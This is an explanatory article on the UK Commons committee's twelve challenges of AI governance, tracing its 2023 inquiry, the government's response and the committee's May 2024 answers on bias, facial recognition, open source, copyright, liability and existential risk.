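# The UK Commons committee's Twelve Challenges of AI Governance

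## The inquiry and the twelve challenges, October 2022 to August 2023

The Twelve Challenges of AI Governance are problems that, in the view of a committee of British MPs, any system for governing artificial intelligence has to address. They are bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to compute, the black box, open source, intellectual property and copyright, liability, employment, international coordination, and the existential challenge. The list first appeared on 31 August 2023 in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the interim report of an inquiry that ran until May 2024.

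The Commons has a select committee for each government department, with up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The members come from several parties, and ministers cannot be members. A committee can call for witnesses and papers, publish its findings and make recommendations, and the government has committed to replying, usually within 60 days. It cannot make law or compel a minister to attend. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* adds that replies often come late and that committees have little means of enforcing even a formal summons.

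Greg Clark, a former Conservative minister, chaired the inquiry, which opened on 20 October 2022. The committee's notice, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, mentioned biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decisions. ChatGPT came out the next month. By the time of its interim report, the committee had received over 100 written submissions and questioned 24 witnesses, including academics, technology companies, teachers, a trade union leader and the police.

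On 29 March 2023, during the hearings, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the government's plan, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), usually called the white paper. It sets out five principles: AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; they should be appropriately transparent and explainable; they should be fair; someone should be accountable for how they are governed; and people should be able to contest harmful outcomes and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own sectors, with no new law and no new AI regulator. Ministers expected to add a duty later for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked.

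### Why the committee wrote a list

Clark's committee thought AI needed an urgent response but admitted that the best response to each problem was not yet obvious. It contrasted the slow regulation of social media with the Warnock Report of 1984, an official inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology that led to what the committee regarded as successful regulation of a new field. Social media had grown for some 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms, and the Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament in 2023. The comparison with embryology is a little generous, because embryology happened in clinics and laboratories that a regulator could license, whereas the committee described AI as a general-purpose technology that people already used daily.

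The committee could agree on a list of problems before it had answers, and the minutes for 19 July 2023 record no vote against any paragraph. Clark said the purpose was public confidence in AI, in a statement quoted in Digital Health's article *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*.

### Bias, privacy and the facial recognition example

The bias challenge starts with training data, which people compile. Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the committee it was an illusion to think that such data is neutral. Unless developers correct for the bias, a model reproduces it. The committee's examples included recruitment tools that associate women's names with traditionally female roles, racial bias in insurance pricing, and face recognition that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The committee's test is whether AI creates or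 perpetuates biases "that society finds unacceptable". The test leaves open who decides what society finds unacceptable, and which statistical measure of fairness a regulator should use when several conflict.

The privacy challenge is defined similarly, as the use of personal information in ways that go beyond what the public wants. Nearly all of the committee's discussion of it is about police facial recognition. Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police, had told the committee that some shops already used the technology too, but this section does not discuss private use.

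In live facial recognition, cameras on a police van scan people walking past. Software measures each face and compares it with images on a watchlist, which the Met draws up for one deployment and then deletes. In 2023 those lists held 8,000 or 9,000 people, and just over 10,000 for the coronation of King Charles III. Each comparison produces a score. If the score passes a threshold the police have set, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but more wanted people go undetected.

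Chiswick told the committee that 2023 had so far brought six deployments, four true alerts, no false alerts and two arrests. The other two alerts were also correct matches, but officers decided against an arrest. She counted each van as a deployment, and the six vans were used in three operations, in Camden, Islington and at the coronation (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

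Four correct alerts out of four is weak evidence that the system is accurate. If half of all alerts were false, four true ones in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, put to Chiswick a figure that 81% of the people flagged had been innocent. At that rate four true alerts in a row would happen about once in 770 tries, so the result does count against the system having been that bad in 2023. But the interim report doesn't give the number of faces scanned, so nobody can say how often the system wrongly flags a passer-by. The Met's own estimate for its current setting was 1 in 6,000, or about ten people in a crowd of 60,000, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. By December 2023 Chiswick was reporting two false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK police use of facial recognition probed by lawmakers*.

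The National Physical Laboratory, a publicly funded measurement institute, tested the Met's facial recognition algorithm, and Tony Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. He told the committee that the live system recognised about 90% of the people it should have. The rate was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black women, though the gap could be due to chance. False matches were more troubling because the system began to show a bias against Black men and women at low thresholds. At 0.6 or above, the variation by race, age and gender was statistically insignificant, according to a summary of the study by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge.

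Mansfield believed the Met had been operating outside the biased range. But the committee quoted documents from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, indicating that the force had frequently run the system below 0.6, and as low as 0.55, in 2017 and 2018, and that its policy still suggested the threshold could vary. Both accounts may be right, since Mansfield seems to have meant recent practice. In *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council took the study as evidence that fair settings exist. Big Brother Watch (2023) took it as confirmation of race and sex biases that only the police's choice of settings would control. The committee reported the dispute but did not recommend a legal minimum for the threshold.

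A good result for one algorithm is also little evidence of how another will perform. Mansfield had found no errors when the Met's algorithm, made by NEC, searched stored images after the event. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* that it had only just learned of historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the UK use to search the Police National Database. That algorithm is a different product, which the Home Office evaluated in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Live scanning in London had meanwhile grown to more than three million people a year. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025), Big Brother Watch objected that 80% of those wrongly flagged were Black.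 Judging from that figure whether the algorithm is biased would also require the number of errors and the ethnic make-up of the crowds.

### Misrepresentation, data and compute

The misrepresentation challenge concerns material that deliberately shows people doing or saying things they never did or said. The word "deliberately" excludes falsehoods that chatbots produce by accident, which the report mentions elsewhere. Paul Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, described how still images can be turned into a video of a politician saying invented words. The committee worried about elections and fraud. Many financial firms use voice recognition as a security check over the telephone, and AI can already imitate a customer's voice. The committee did not say whether responsibility should lie with the person who makes a fake, the company whose tool made it, or the platform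 that carries it.

Access to data is a competition problem because the most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery firm Exscientia, told the committee that 40% of his employees were laboratory biologists generating data, which suggests how much a company may have to spend if it doesn't already have the data it needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wanted a law giving researchers access to the largest technology companies' data. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, wanted new open datasets. The committee chose neither proposal, and it did not discuss how wider access would affect its own challenges on privacy and copyright, though much of the data is personal or belongs to someone.

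Compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, is costly, so the largest companies have most of it. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned that university researchers could be left behind. The government had already announced an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and a separate AI research facility, for which the white paper gives a figure of £900 million. The committee noted these plans but didn't ask how much capacity would be enough or who should get priority. It also noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give early or priority access to their models for research and safety, which helps people test those models but doesn't help universities train their own.

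### The black box and open source

The committee calls a model a black box if nobody can explain, in terms people understand, how it gets from input to output. Such models are hard to reconcile with the government's second principle, appropriate transparency and explainability. The law firm Burges Salmon told the committee that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be.

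Witnesses disagreed about how far to accept this. Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future models must be black boxes, and wanted society to demand that developers make their systems more explicable. Hopkins said his company's models were not black boxes, because scientists could connect a prediction with the data behind it, and needed to. On the other side, Joseph of the telecoms company BT said the human brain is the ultimate black box. A group of researchers and doctors in Birmingham wrote that much of medicine is already fairly opaque, and that explainability is desirable for a treatment but should not be an absolute requirement if trials have shown the treatment to be safe and effective.

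The Birmingham argument is good where a trial is possible. A hospital can count how many tumours a scanner finds and misses without knowing how it finds them. The argument is weaker when a public body refuses someone a benefit, because an average success rate gives that person no reasons to contest. The Public Law Project came closer to this concern when it argued in its evidence that explanations would help public trust. Osborne had framed the challenge as how far an AI should be able to explain itself. The committee did not say how far, or whether the answer should differ between uses.

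Open source is the only challenge the committee worded as a trade-off. It said that open code may promote transparency and innovation, while proprietary code may concentrate market power but make the regulation of harms more dependable. In support of openness, Creative Commons argued that it lowers the cost of entry and spreads the capacity to build AI beyond a few firms, and the Tony Blair Institute pointed out that the internet runs on open-source work. Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on AI in medicine, wanted health authorities to encourage open platforms that others can inspect and test.

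The case against openness came mostly from OpenAI's published material and press interviews. The company had withheld details of the size, hardware and training data of GPT-4, then its most advanced model, citing competition and safety. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, argued that as models become more powerful, it becomes easy to do great harm with them, so developers should not want to disclose them. The committee noted the paradox of the company's name. OpenAI's two reasons arguably deserve different weight, since a safety rule should apply whether or not it suits the company commercially.

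The committee's use of the word "code" also obscures the choice, because the code that runs a large model is a small part of what someone needs to use it. The rest is the weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can publish either the code or the weights and keep the other private. It can also show a model to a regulator without releasing it to anybody else, which would allow much of the inspection van der Schaar wanted and address much of Sutskever's worry. The committee did not consider these middle positions or resolve the choice between open and closed.

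### Copyright, liability and employment

The committee leaned further towards one side on copyright than it did elsewhere, saying that policy must establish the rights of the people whose work AI uses, "and these rights must be enforced". Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of UK Music, said that anyone using another person's work needs permission, and that AI companies were feeding songs into their models without it. He had seen no evidence of a company asking for a licence. The government had proposed a copyright exception that would allow text and data mining for any purpose, but withdrew it in February 2023 after the creative industries objected. An existing exception, from 2014, covers only non-commercial research. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance thought the withdrawal was a mistake that would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits. With court cases pending and officials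 drafting a voluntary code, the committee did not settle whether training a model on a protected work requires a licence, which is the question that matters most to both sides.

The liability challenge is whether developers or providers should be liable for harm when third parties misuse their technology. Modern AI products have long supply chains, in which one company's model may run on another's servers, use a third's data, and be part of a product that a fourth sells. The Trades Union Congress said this makes it hard to identify who is responsible when a tool discriminates. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, on providers including intermediaries, and on end users. DeepMind also favoured spreading responsibility, based on which part of the chain is most likely to lead to harm and what each company can practically do.

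That is less agreement than it sounds. Suppose an employer buys software that screens job applicants, the software relies on another company's general model, and it turns down women more often than men. The employer cannot see how the model was trained, and the model's developer cannot see how the employer is using it. Under DeepMind's test, the developer could reasonably point to what it was unable to know. The Ada Lovelace Institute's approach would give each of them duties from the start, but duties to a regulator do not by themselves settle whom a rejected applicant can sue. The committee discussed compliance and liability without separating them. Its wording is also about third parties who do harm, which fits the screening example poorly because nobody in it set out to harm anyone.

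The witnesses broadly agreed that AI would change employment, but some were more optimistic than others. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, thought its effect on jobs could be as large as that of the industrial revolution. Osborne thought routine tasks and low-level decisions would be automated very quickly. Fleming acknowledged that performers were losing some work but said AI also offered them new sources of income. Hugh Milward of Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, described AI as a co-pilot that would augment people rather than replace them. The committee concluded that policymakers must anticipate and manage the disruption. Vallance had asked which jobs and sectors would be hit hardest and what the plans were for retraining, but the chapter contains no answer to either question.

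### International coordination and the existential challenge

By mid-2023 the European Union was negotiating an AI Act that sorts systems by risk and bans some outright, the White House was asking companies to act responsibly, and Britain had a set of principles. Osborne argued for harmonised principles because countries face very similar problems. An association of technology lawyers told the committee that the EU and the United States would probably set the standard whatever Britain did. The committee wanted the twelve challenges to be the basis for discussion at the AI safety summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced for later that year. It asked for as wide a range of countries as possible to be invited, and for a separate forum where liberal democracies could protect one another against hostile users of AI. It did not say what each group should decide, and some of the states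 invited to the summit might well be the ones the forum was meant to guard against.

The last challenge is the most tentatively worded. The committee wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if that is possible, governance must provide "protections for national security". The challenge covers several different fears. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described AI helping to develop new biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation between states, and a weakening of nuclear deterrence. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, had said publicly that within two years models could pose threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's taskforce on advanced models, feared an AI beyond human control that might make humanity obsolete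 or destroy it. National security measures are a natural response to weapons, but it is much less clear what they would do about loss of control.

Osborne thought such predictions could come true and saw the international framework for nuclear weapons as a template. His co-researcher Michael Cohen illustrated the argument with a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but in fact kills everyone. If every government knows what the button does, none will race to reach it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on every government knowing, and in 2023 the experts disagreed about the danger. The white paper called existential risks "high impact but low probability". Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, complained that attention to them crowds out rational discussion of anything else. Even governments that did agree would need a way to inspect one another, which the committee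 noted would be a significant technical and diplomatic challenge.

The committee gave no probability of its own. It included the challenge on its list even though an earlier chapter suggests that most members found Hogarth's fear remote. In that chapter, the committee wrote that people should not view AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions".

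### What the committee asked for

The committee made one recommendation in its chapter on the twelve challenges, that the government's approach should address each of them through domestic policy and international engagement (paragraph 88). The committee set no order of priority and no test for when a challenge had been met.

The committee made more specific requests in the next chapter. It accepted the white paper's reliance on existing regulators as a sensible start, because new bodies take time to build, but warned that resolving all twelve challenges might need stronger central coordination. It asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the staff, money and legal powers to apply the five principles. This would have been useful for a challenge like bias, where the fairness principle applies, but of little use for compute or employment, since none of the five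 principles deals with who owns supercomputers or what happens to people who lose their jobs.

The committee also wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would announce the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament. At a minimum, the bill would create the due regard duty that ministers had said they might introduce. The committee wanted it then mainly because this would be the last session before a general election, and it thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025 if the government missed that session. By then, the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that companies followed everywhere, and Britain would find it hard to displace. The government replied on 16 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, and the committee returned to all twelve challenges with its own answers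 in May 2024.

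## How government and practitioners used the list, and its weaknesses as a tool

### Bletchley Park

The committee had asked for its twelve challenges to be the basis for discussion at the AI safety summit, which the government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers focused more narrowly on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement about those risks.

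Clark praised the government for the summit but objected to its emphasis on existential risk from frontier AI, which he called "just one of the 12 governance challenges" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023). He wanted ministers to also prioritise near-term challenges, such as bias, faked speech, the exposure of personal data, and the choice between open-source and proprietary models.

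Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave the best answer when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the organisers counted bias as a safety risk. The new AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test advanced models, had presented on bias and social harms at the summit. In a demonstration by its researchers, a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the person asking was working class. Emran Mian, a senior official at the department, called the supposed split between near-term and existential risks "massively oversold".

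The summit's discussions came closer to the list than Clark's comment suggests. Clifford described three questions the countries had left unanswered. One was open source. Another was whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. The third was what to do about the very small number of companies that can afford to train the largest models, which is close to the committee's compute challenge.

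But Clark's complaint applies to what the summit produced. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. The tests were for extreme risks, especially to national security, so a model could pass them all and still give working-class users worse advice.

### The government's reply

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill, as Clark complained in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). Two days later he asked Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, to reconsider. She answered that the government would eventually have to legislate but needed to understand the risks first (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Clark wrote to her about AI governance the next day, and the committee later published her letter of 24 November.

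The government's formal reply to the interim report appeared between those two letters, on 16 November, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2023). This was about two weeks after the 31 October deadline given in Mondaq's *UK AI regulation government report highlights 12 challenges with AI*.

According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, the government agreed with all twelve challenges and described what it had already done about them. It pointed to the summit, the AI Safety Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, and a paper on safety practices for frontier developers. *AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, also lists a new team in the department to monitor AI risks, more emphasis on digital skills in schools, and more chances for adults to retrain. The government wrote that "rather than rushing to legislate"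 it wanted to learn what models could do, in a passage the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted in its final report.

Bristows complained that much of the government's response repeated earlier statements. The complaint seems fair, but the committee had made repetition easy. By Wiggin's count, it had made nine recommendations and put all twelve challenges in one of them, so ministers could accept the whole list at once and then describe work already under way. The committee had asked how they would address each challenge, but most of the measures Wiggin names were about frontier models, and testing those for dangerous capabilities does not, for example, help songwriters get licence fees.

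The government answered specific requests more clearly. At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 13 December, Clark asked Donelan how a one-clause bill creating the due regard duty could stifle innovation. She replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and she ruled out any AI bill in that parliamentary session. She also conceded that her department had not formally done the regulatory gap analysis, but argued that a single one might be out of date within months. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, said that regulators mostly had the legal powers they needed and that the open questions were about guidance.

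Clark compared the gap analysis to preparing for a pandemic without knowing what the threat will be. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to review the gaps in regulators' powers. The request for this one defined piece of work had prompted more government action in six months than the list of twelve problems, which the government already agreed with.

### Sorting the twelve into the government's categories

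The promise was part of the department's response to its white paper consultation, which also divided AI risks into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. Societal harms include discrimination in recruitment and the use of creative work without permission. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by using a drug discovery model to design dangerous compounds. Autonomy risks, which the department had earlier called loss of control, come from systems that act without enough human direction. The department said its examples were not exhaustive or in order of priority.

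Sorting the committee's challenges into these categories quickly shows what kind of list the committee made. The table uses the department's own placement of a challenge where there is one, and otherwise goes by the challenge's wording.

| Challenge | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal harms | The department lists it there |
| Privacy | Societal harms and misuse | The department lists data protection, but a stalker could also use AI to identify a stranger |
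| Misrepresentation | Societal harms and misuse | The department lists false content, and a fraudster who clones a voice is misusing AI |
| Access to data | None of its own | It is a shortage, which the department touches on only through competition |
| Access to compute | None of its own | As for data |
| Black box | None | It makes harms of every kind harder to find |
| Open source | None | It is a choice with risks on both sides |
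| Copyright | Societal harms | The department lists it there |
| Liability | None | It arises after a harm of any kind |
| Employment | Societal harms | The department lists it there |
| International coordination | None | It is a way of dealing with risks |
| Existential | Misuse and autonomy | It covers both engineered weapons and loss of control |

Three of the challenges fit one category, three fit two, and six have no category of their own. The challenges of access to data and access to compute are the hardest to place. The department's concern that a few firms might entrench their power in AI markets covers part of both. It does not cover a university laboratory that cannot afford to train a model, which would have the same difficulty even in a perfectly competitive market. The department described its spending on public supercomputers (more than £1.5 billion committed in 2023) in a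 separate passage about support for the industry.

Some risks in the government's three categories don't fit neatly into the committee's twelve challenges. Using a model to break into a hospital's computers is plainly misuse, but none of the challenges is about cybercrime. The liability challenge would cover who pays, and the existential challenge mentions national security, but neither is a natural place to look. The department also included content that is false by accident, which the committee's definition of misrepresentation leaves out. Autonomy risks, one of the government's three categories, get only half of one challenge.

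An official looking for ways AI could hurt people would do better to start with the three categories. The twelve challenges are more useful for remembering what a government has to provide, decide or negotiate, most of which a catalogue of harms leaves out.

### How practitioners used the list

Law firms took up the list within weeks. Lewis Silkin used its title for a client briefing, *The 12 challenges of AI governance* (2023). CMS's *Governing AI in the UK* restated the twelve challenges, and Digital Health reproduced them for readers in health technology. Mondaq's article also repeated all twelve. It gave its advice on what technology businesses should do next under a separate heading, starting with the government's deadline for replying.

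A client can learn from a briefing like this what MPs are worried about, but still has to work out which of the twelve challenges matter to its own business, which is most of the work. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for example, would care a great deal about bias, privacy, the black box and liability, but could mostly disregard access to compute.

Wiggin's summary of the list also changed its meaning. On open source, it left out the trade-off the committee had described and kept only the danger that a few companies might control the code, so a reader could easily think the committee favoured open source. Wiggin also wrote that AI in national security "presents a potential threat to human life", without the committee's qualifier, "Some people think".

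Some firms also misattributed the list. Lewis Silkin described the committee as part of the UK government, and DAC Beachcroft credited the August 2023 report to the department that the committee scrutinises. A client could therefore take the list as a fair sign of the rules to come, when it indicated the questions that ministers would have to answer.

Fewer documents applied the list. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), compiled in January 2024 as background reading for a roundtable run by the think tank Demos and the research organisation GovAI, gives the interim report its own section, between the white paper and the Bletchley summit. Seger therefore treats the list as something anyone discussing British AI policy should know, but takes the briefing's headings from the history of policy rather than from the twelve challenges.

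Burges Salmon came closer to analysis when the government responded to the committee's final report in 2025. The firm set the committee's points beside the ministers' replies, so readers could see which points ministers had answered. But it grouped the challenges under one heading, listing bias testing, privacy, competition, electoral integrity and deepfakes together. A separate row for each challenge would have been more informative, because blank spaces would have shown where ministers had no answer.

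The clearest example of an analysis organised by the list is the committee's own final report, which went through all twelve challenges again. In it, the committee wrote that debates about regulating AI had "often centred around" them. That is a generous reading, because people would have debated copyright, bias and open source even without the list, and the government had used different headings at Bletchley and in February 2024.

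None of this shows how much the list was used in private. Law firms write client briefings quickly to report news, and a company that had built its internal risk register around the twelve challenges would have little reason to publish the register.

### Weaknesses of the list

One weakness of the list, as the sorting exercise showed, is that it mixes different kinds of challenge. Bias and job losses are harms, data and compute are scarce inputs, open source is a trade-off, and liability and international coordination are tasks for lawmakers and diplomats. The committee asked the government to "address" all twelve, but that means something different for each kind: reducing bias, supplying compute, making a choice about open source, and negotiating with other countries. Nobody can therefore measure a government's progress with a single score or by counting the challenges it has dealt with.

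The committee was setting out what policymakers had to deal with, and never presented the list as a classification of risks. A list restricted to harms would have been tidier but a worse reminder, because it would have left out compute and liability. Mixing harms with other kinds of issues does little damage when the list serves as a meeting agenda, but it causes problems when somebody uses the list to measure progress.

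The challenges also overlap. Police facial recognition raises concerns about both bias and privacy, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that without comprehensive regulation nobody could guarantee that it would be accurate or proportionate. An imitation of an actor's voice can involve misrepresentation, employment, liability and perhaps copyright. If a different official is responsible for each challenge, each may reasonably assume that another is handling the case.

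Overlap is a fairly mild fault in a checklist, because it is better to notice a problem twice than to miss it. In its final report, the committee sensibly argued that regulators with overlapping responsibilities need ways to refer cases to each other and investigate jointly.

A more serious weakness is that the list does not show where progress on one challenge could set back another. Wider access to data can weaken privacy and copyright protections. Publishing a powerful model would let others benefit from the compute used to train it, but Clifford told MPs that opponents regard this as "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can take the model back. Twelve challenges make 66 pairs. Most of them don't conflict, so a user could check the likely ones in an afternoon, but the committee did not do this.

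The committee also left the challenges unranked, which doesn't help ministers choose which to address first with a limited budget and number of bills. It had a good reason, since any ranking would have to weigh a remote catastrophe against smaller harms that happen every day, and the existential challenge could come first or last depending on how they are weighed. The cross-party committee might well have lost its unanimity if it had tried to settle this. Clark could be bolder when he spoke for himself, and his comment on Bletchley amounts to a partial ranking.

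The challenges had no agreed order, so the budget served as a rough ranking. The government had given the AI Safety Institute £100 million for two financial years. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help the existing regulators, on whom its whole approach to everyday harms depended. Spending is a crude guide to priorities, because some problems are more expensive than others, and the institute needed computing power as well as staff. Still, a tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with the government's agreement with all twelve challenges and its claim that it was not putting some risks ahead of others.

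The most damaging weakness in practice is that no challenge has an owner, a deadline or a measure of success. By contrast, the team that runs the government's own risk register identifies who is responsible for each risk across government, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The committee might fairly reply that it has no power to assign responsibility, and that it asked ministers how they would address each challenge so that they would supply these details. But it could have said what a satisfactory answer would contain. Five days after the government agreed with all twelve challenges, Holden (2023), writing on behalf of the technology trade association techUK in *Beyond the AI Safety Summit*, was still asking the government to deliver a clear approach to AI governance.

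For some of the challenges, users can supply the missing owner, deadline and measure themselves. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could take responsibility for bias in recruitment, for example. The first deadline could be 30 April 2024, the date by which the department wanted the commission and 13 other regulators to publish their AI strategies. The measure could be the difference between the rates at which a screening tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. A department or a company could then tell within a year whether anything had improved.

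The same exercise fails for employment. None of the 14 regulators is responsible for people who lose their jobs to automation, and employment could fall for many reasons besides AI. An official who tries to fill in that row will at least discover that nobody is clearly responsible for the challenge, which was not apparent from the government's agreement with it.

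## The committee's own answers, May 2024

Clark's committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election, and published it on 28 May. The committee "rushed out" the report, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a briefing by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's minutes list five members present, all Conservatives, without Clark. They record no vote against any paragraph, but every Labour and Scottish National Party member was absent, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence of cross-party support.

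The committee kept its twelve headings but replaced each description of a problem with a position. For example, where it had written in 2023 that AI can introduce or perpetuate biases, it wrote in 2024 that developers and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) must take steps to reduce them. It called the answers its "starter for ten", a quiz-show phrase for a first attempt, and addressed them to whichever party won the election.

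| Challenge | Position in 2024 | Main action proposed | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Acknowledging bias is not enough | Independent testing before use, and published figures on bias in outputs | Government and regulators, by imposing duties on developers and deployers |
| Privacy | Data protection must keep up with AI and strike the right balance | Detailed guidance, with penalties or bans where a use fails | Sectoral regulators |
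| Misrepresentation | People who make fakes, or let them go unchallenged, must answer for it | A new offence for sexual deepfakes, and penalties for slow platforms | Government and regulators |
| Access to data | A competitive industry needs wide access to data | A national data bank, and action against abuse of market power | Government, and the Competition and Markets Authority |
| Access to compute | A competitive industry needs wide access to compute | Published terms for using public supercomputers, and a study of a national cluster | Government |
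| Black box | Some models will remain unexplainable | Put the testing of outputs first | Regulators |
| Open source | What matters is a diverse market | Buy whichever model suits the task | Government and public bodies |
| Copyright | Licensing should govern training on protected work | Payment for past use, licences for future use, and probably a new authority | Government, by compulsion if talks fail |
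| Liability | The courts should not have to settle it alone | Guidance on existing law, and new statute where appropriate | Government and regulators |
| Employment | Education is the main tool | A review of AI's effects on skills and jobs | Government |
| International coordination | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable | Use summits to discuss safety risks and share good practice | Governments |
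| Existential | Not an immediate concern, but not one to ignore | Assess the risk and respond to it | National security services, with the AI Safety Institute |

Some of the answers settle questions that the committee had left open in 2023, such as who should be responsible for a deepfake. The committee now supported a government amendment to criminalise creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. It also wanted regulators to fine platforms that were slow to remove election deepfakes, and to hold their senior leaders personally liable. Fake recordings of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had already circulated widely. The committee proposed no new duty for the companies whose tools are used to make deepfakes.

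The committee's answer on employment is less developed. It quoted the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology has no single inevitable path and that policy should steer AI towards enhancing what workers can do. The committee preferred education, which prepares people for whatever developers and employers choose to do but doesn't steer AI, and it did not explain why.

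### Testing the black box

The committee thought the black box was perhaps the most far-reaching of the twelve challenges, because so much public policy depends on checking the reasons for a decision. An expert paper for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul had reported that researchers could not explain in understandable terms how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The committee expected future models to be just as hard to explain, but thought they might still predict very well. It concluded that regulators should put testing first and also try to find out how a model reached its outputs, while accepting that they may never be certain.

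In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark applied this to bias. He said that biases may not be detectable in how a model is built, so people need to look for unacceptable consequences in what it produces. This is sound for bias, because testers can send a recruitment tool a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the results, without understanding how the tool works.

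A good average is little help to someone contesting a single decision. If an insurer's tool is right about 98% of 10,000 claims, a claimant cannot learn from that figure whether theirs is among the 200 it got wrong. Under access to data, the committee proposed a partial remedy: trained humans should always review decisions that affect people's rights, and the people affected should be able to challenge those decisions. But it also warned that a human reviewer may be unable to check a complex model effectively. A reviewer who cannot see the model's reasons must either decide the case afresh, which loses much of the saving from automation, or approve the output without checking it.

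Shadbolt's 2023 complaint that this attitude is a counsel of despair is also still persuasive, because developers have less reason to make their models explainable once regulators have accepted that they can't. The committee could have limited its acceptance of unexplainable models to cases where tests show they are clearly better than explainable ones.

### Open source as a question about the market

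On open source, the committee changed the question from whether developers should publish their models to whether buyers have enough open and closed models to choose from. It also widened the subject from code alone to include training data and weights, which is an improvement. Its main example was Meta's Llama models. Meta lets people download them, but other developers are not allowed to use them to train generative models, and apps with more than 700 million monthly users need a licence that Meta can refuse. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, so a rule that simply favoured open or closed models would be hard to write.

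The committee cited the volume of investment going into developers of all types as evidence that the market is diverse. This is weak evidence, because a large volume of investment can go to a few companies. The committee itself had written, under the access to data challenge, that a small group of developers leads the field and that their potential dominance arguably harms competition.

A diverse market may also be dangerous. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, told the committee that people were using AI tools to generate such images, and that most of the tools were open source. It wanted regulators to have more oversight of open models and the data behind them before release. The House of Lords heard a similar concern about dangerous capabilities in general, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models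 and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

Ten competing models would pass the committee's market test even if all of them could produce abuse images. Donelan had offered a better test when she said that concern about open release should depend on what a model can do. The committee quoted her, but asked the government only what resources it would give the police and regulators to deal with the consequences.

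### International coordination and existential risk

In 2023 the committee had said that AI governance "must be an international undertaking". By May 2024 it was unconvinced that a global regime was realistic or desirable. It had watched countries compete. G42, a leading AI developer in the United Arab Emirates, said in December 2023 that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. The committee thought some difference between national rules was inevitable, and that it might just be healthy economic competition. (Gilbert + Tobin's summary drops a "not" and has the committee making harmonisation for its own sake the goal.)

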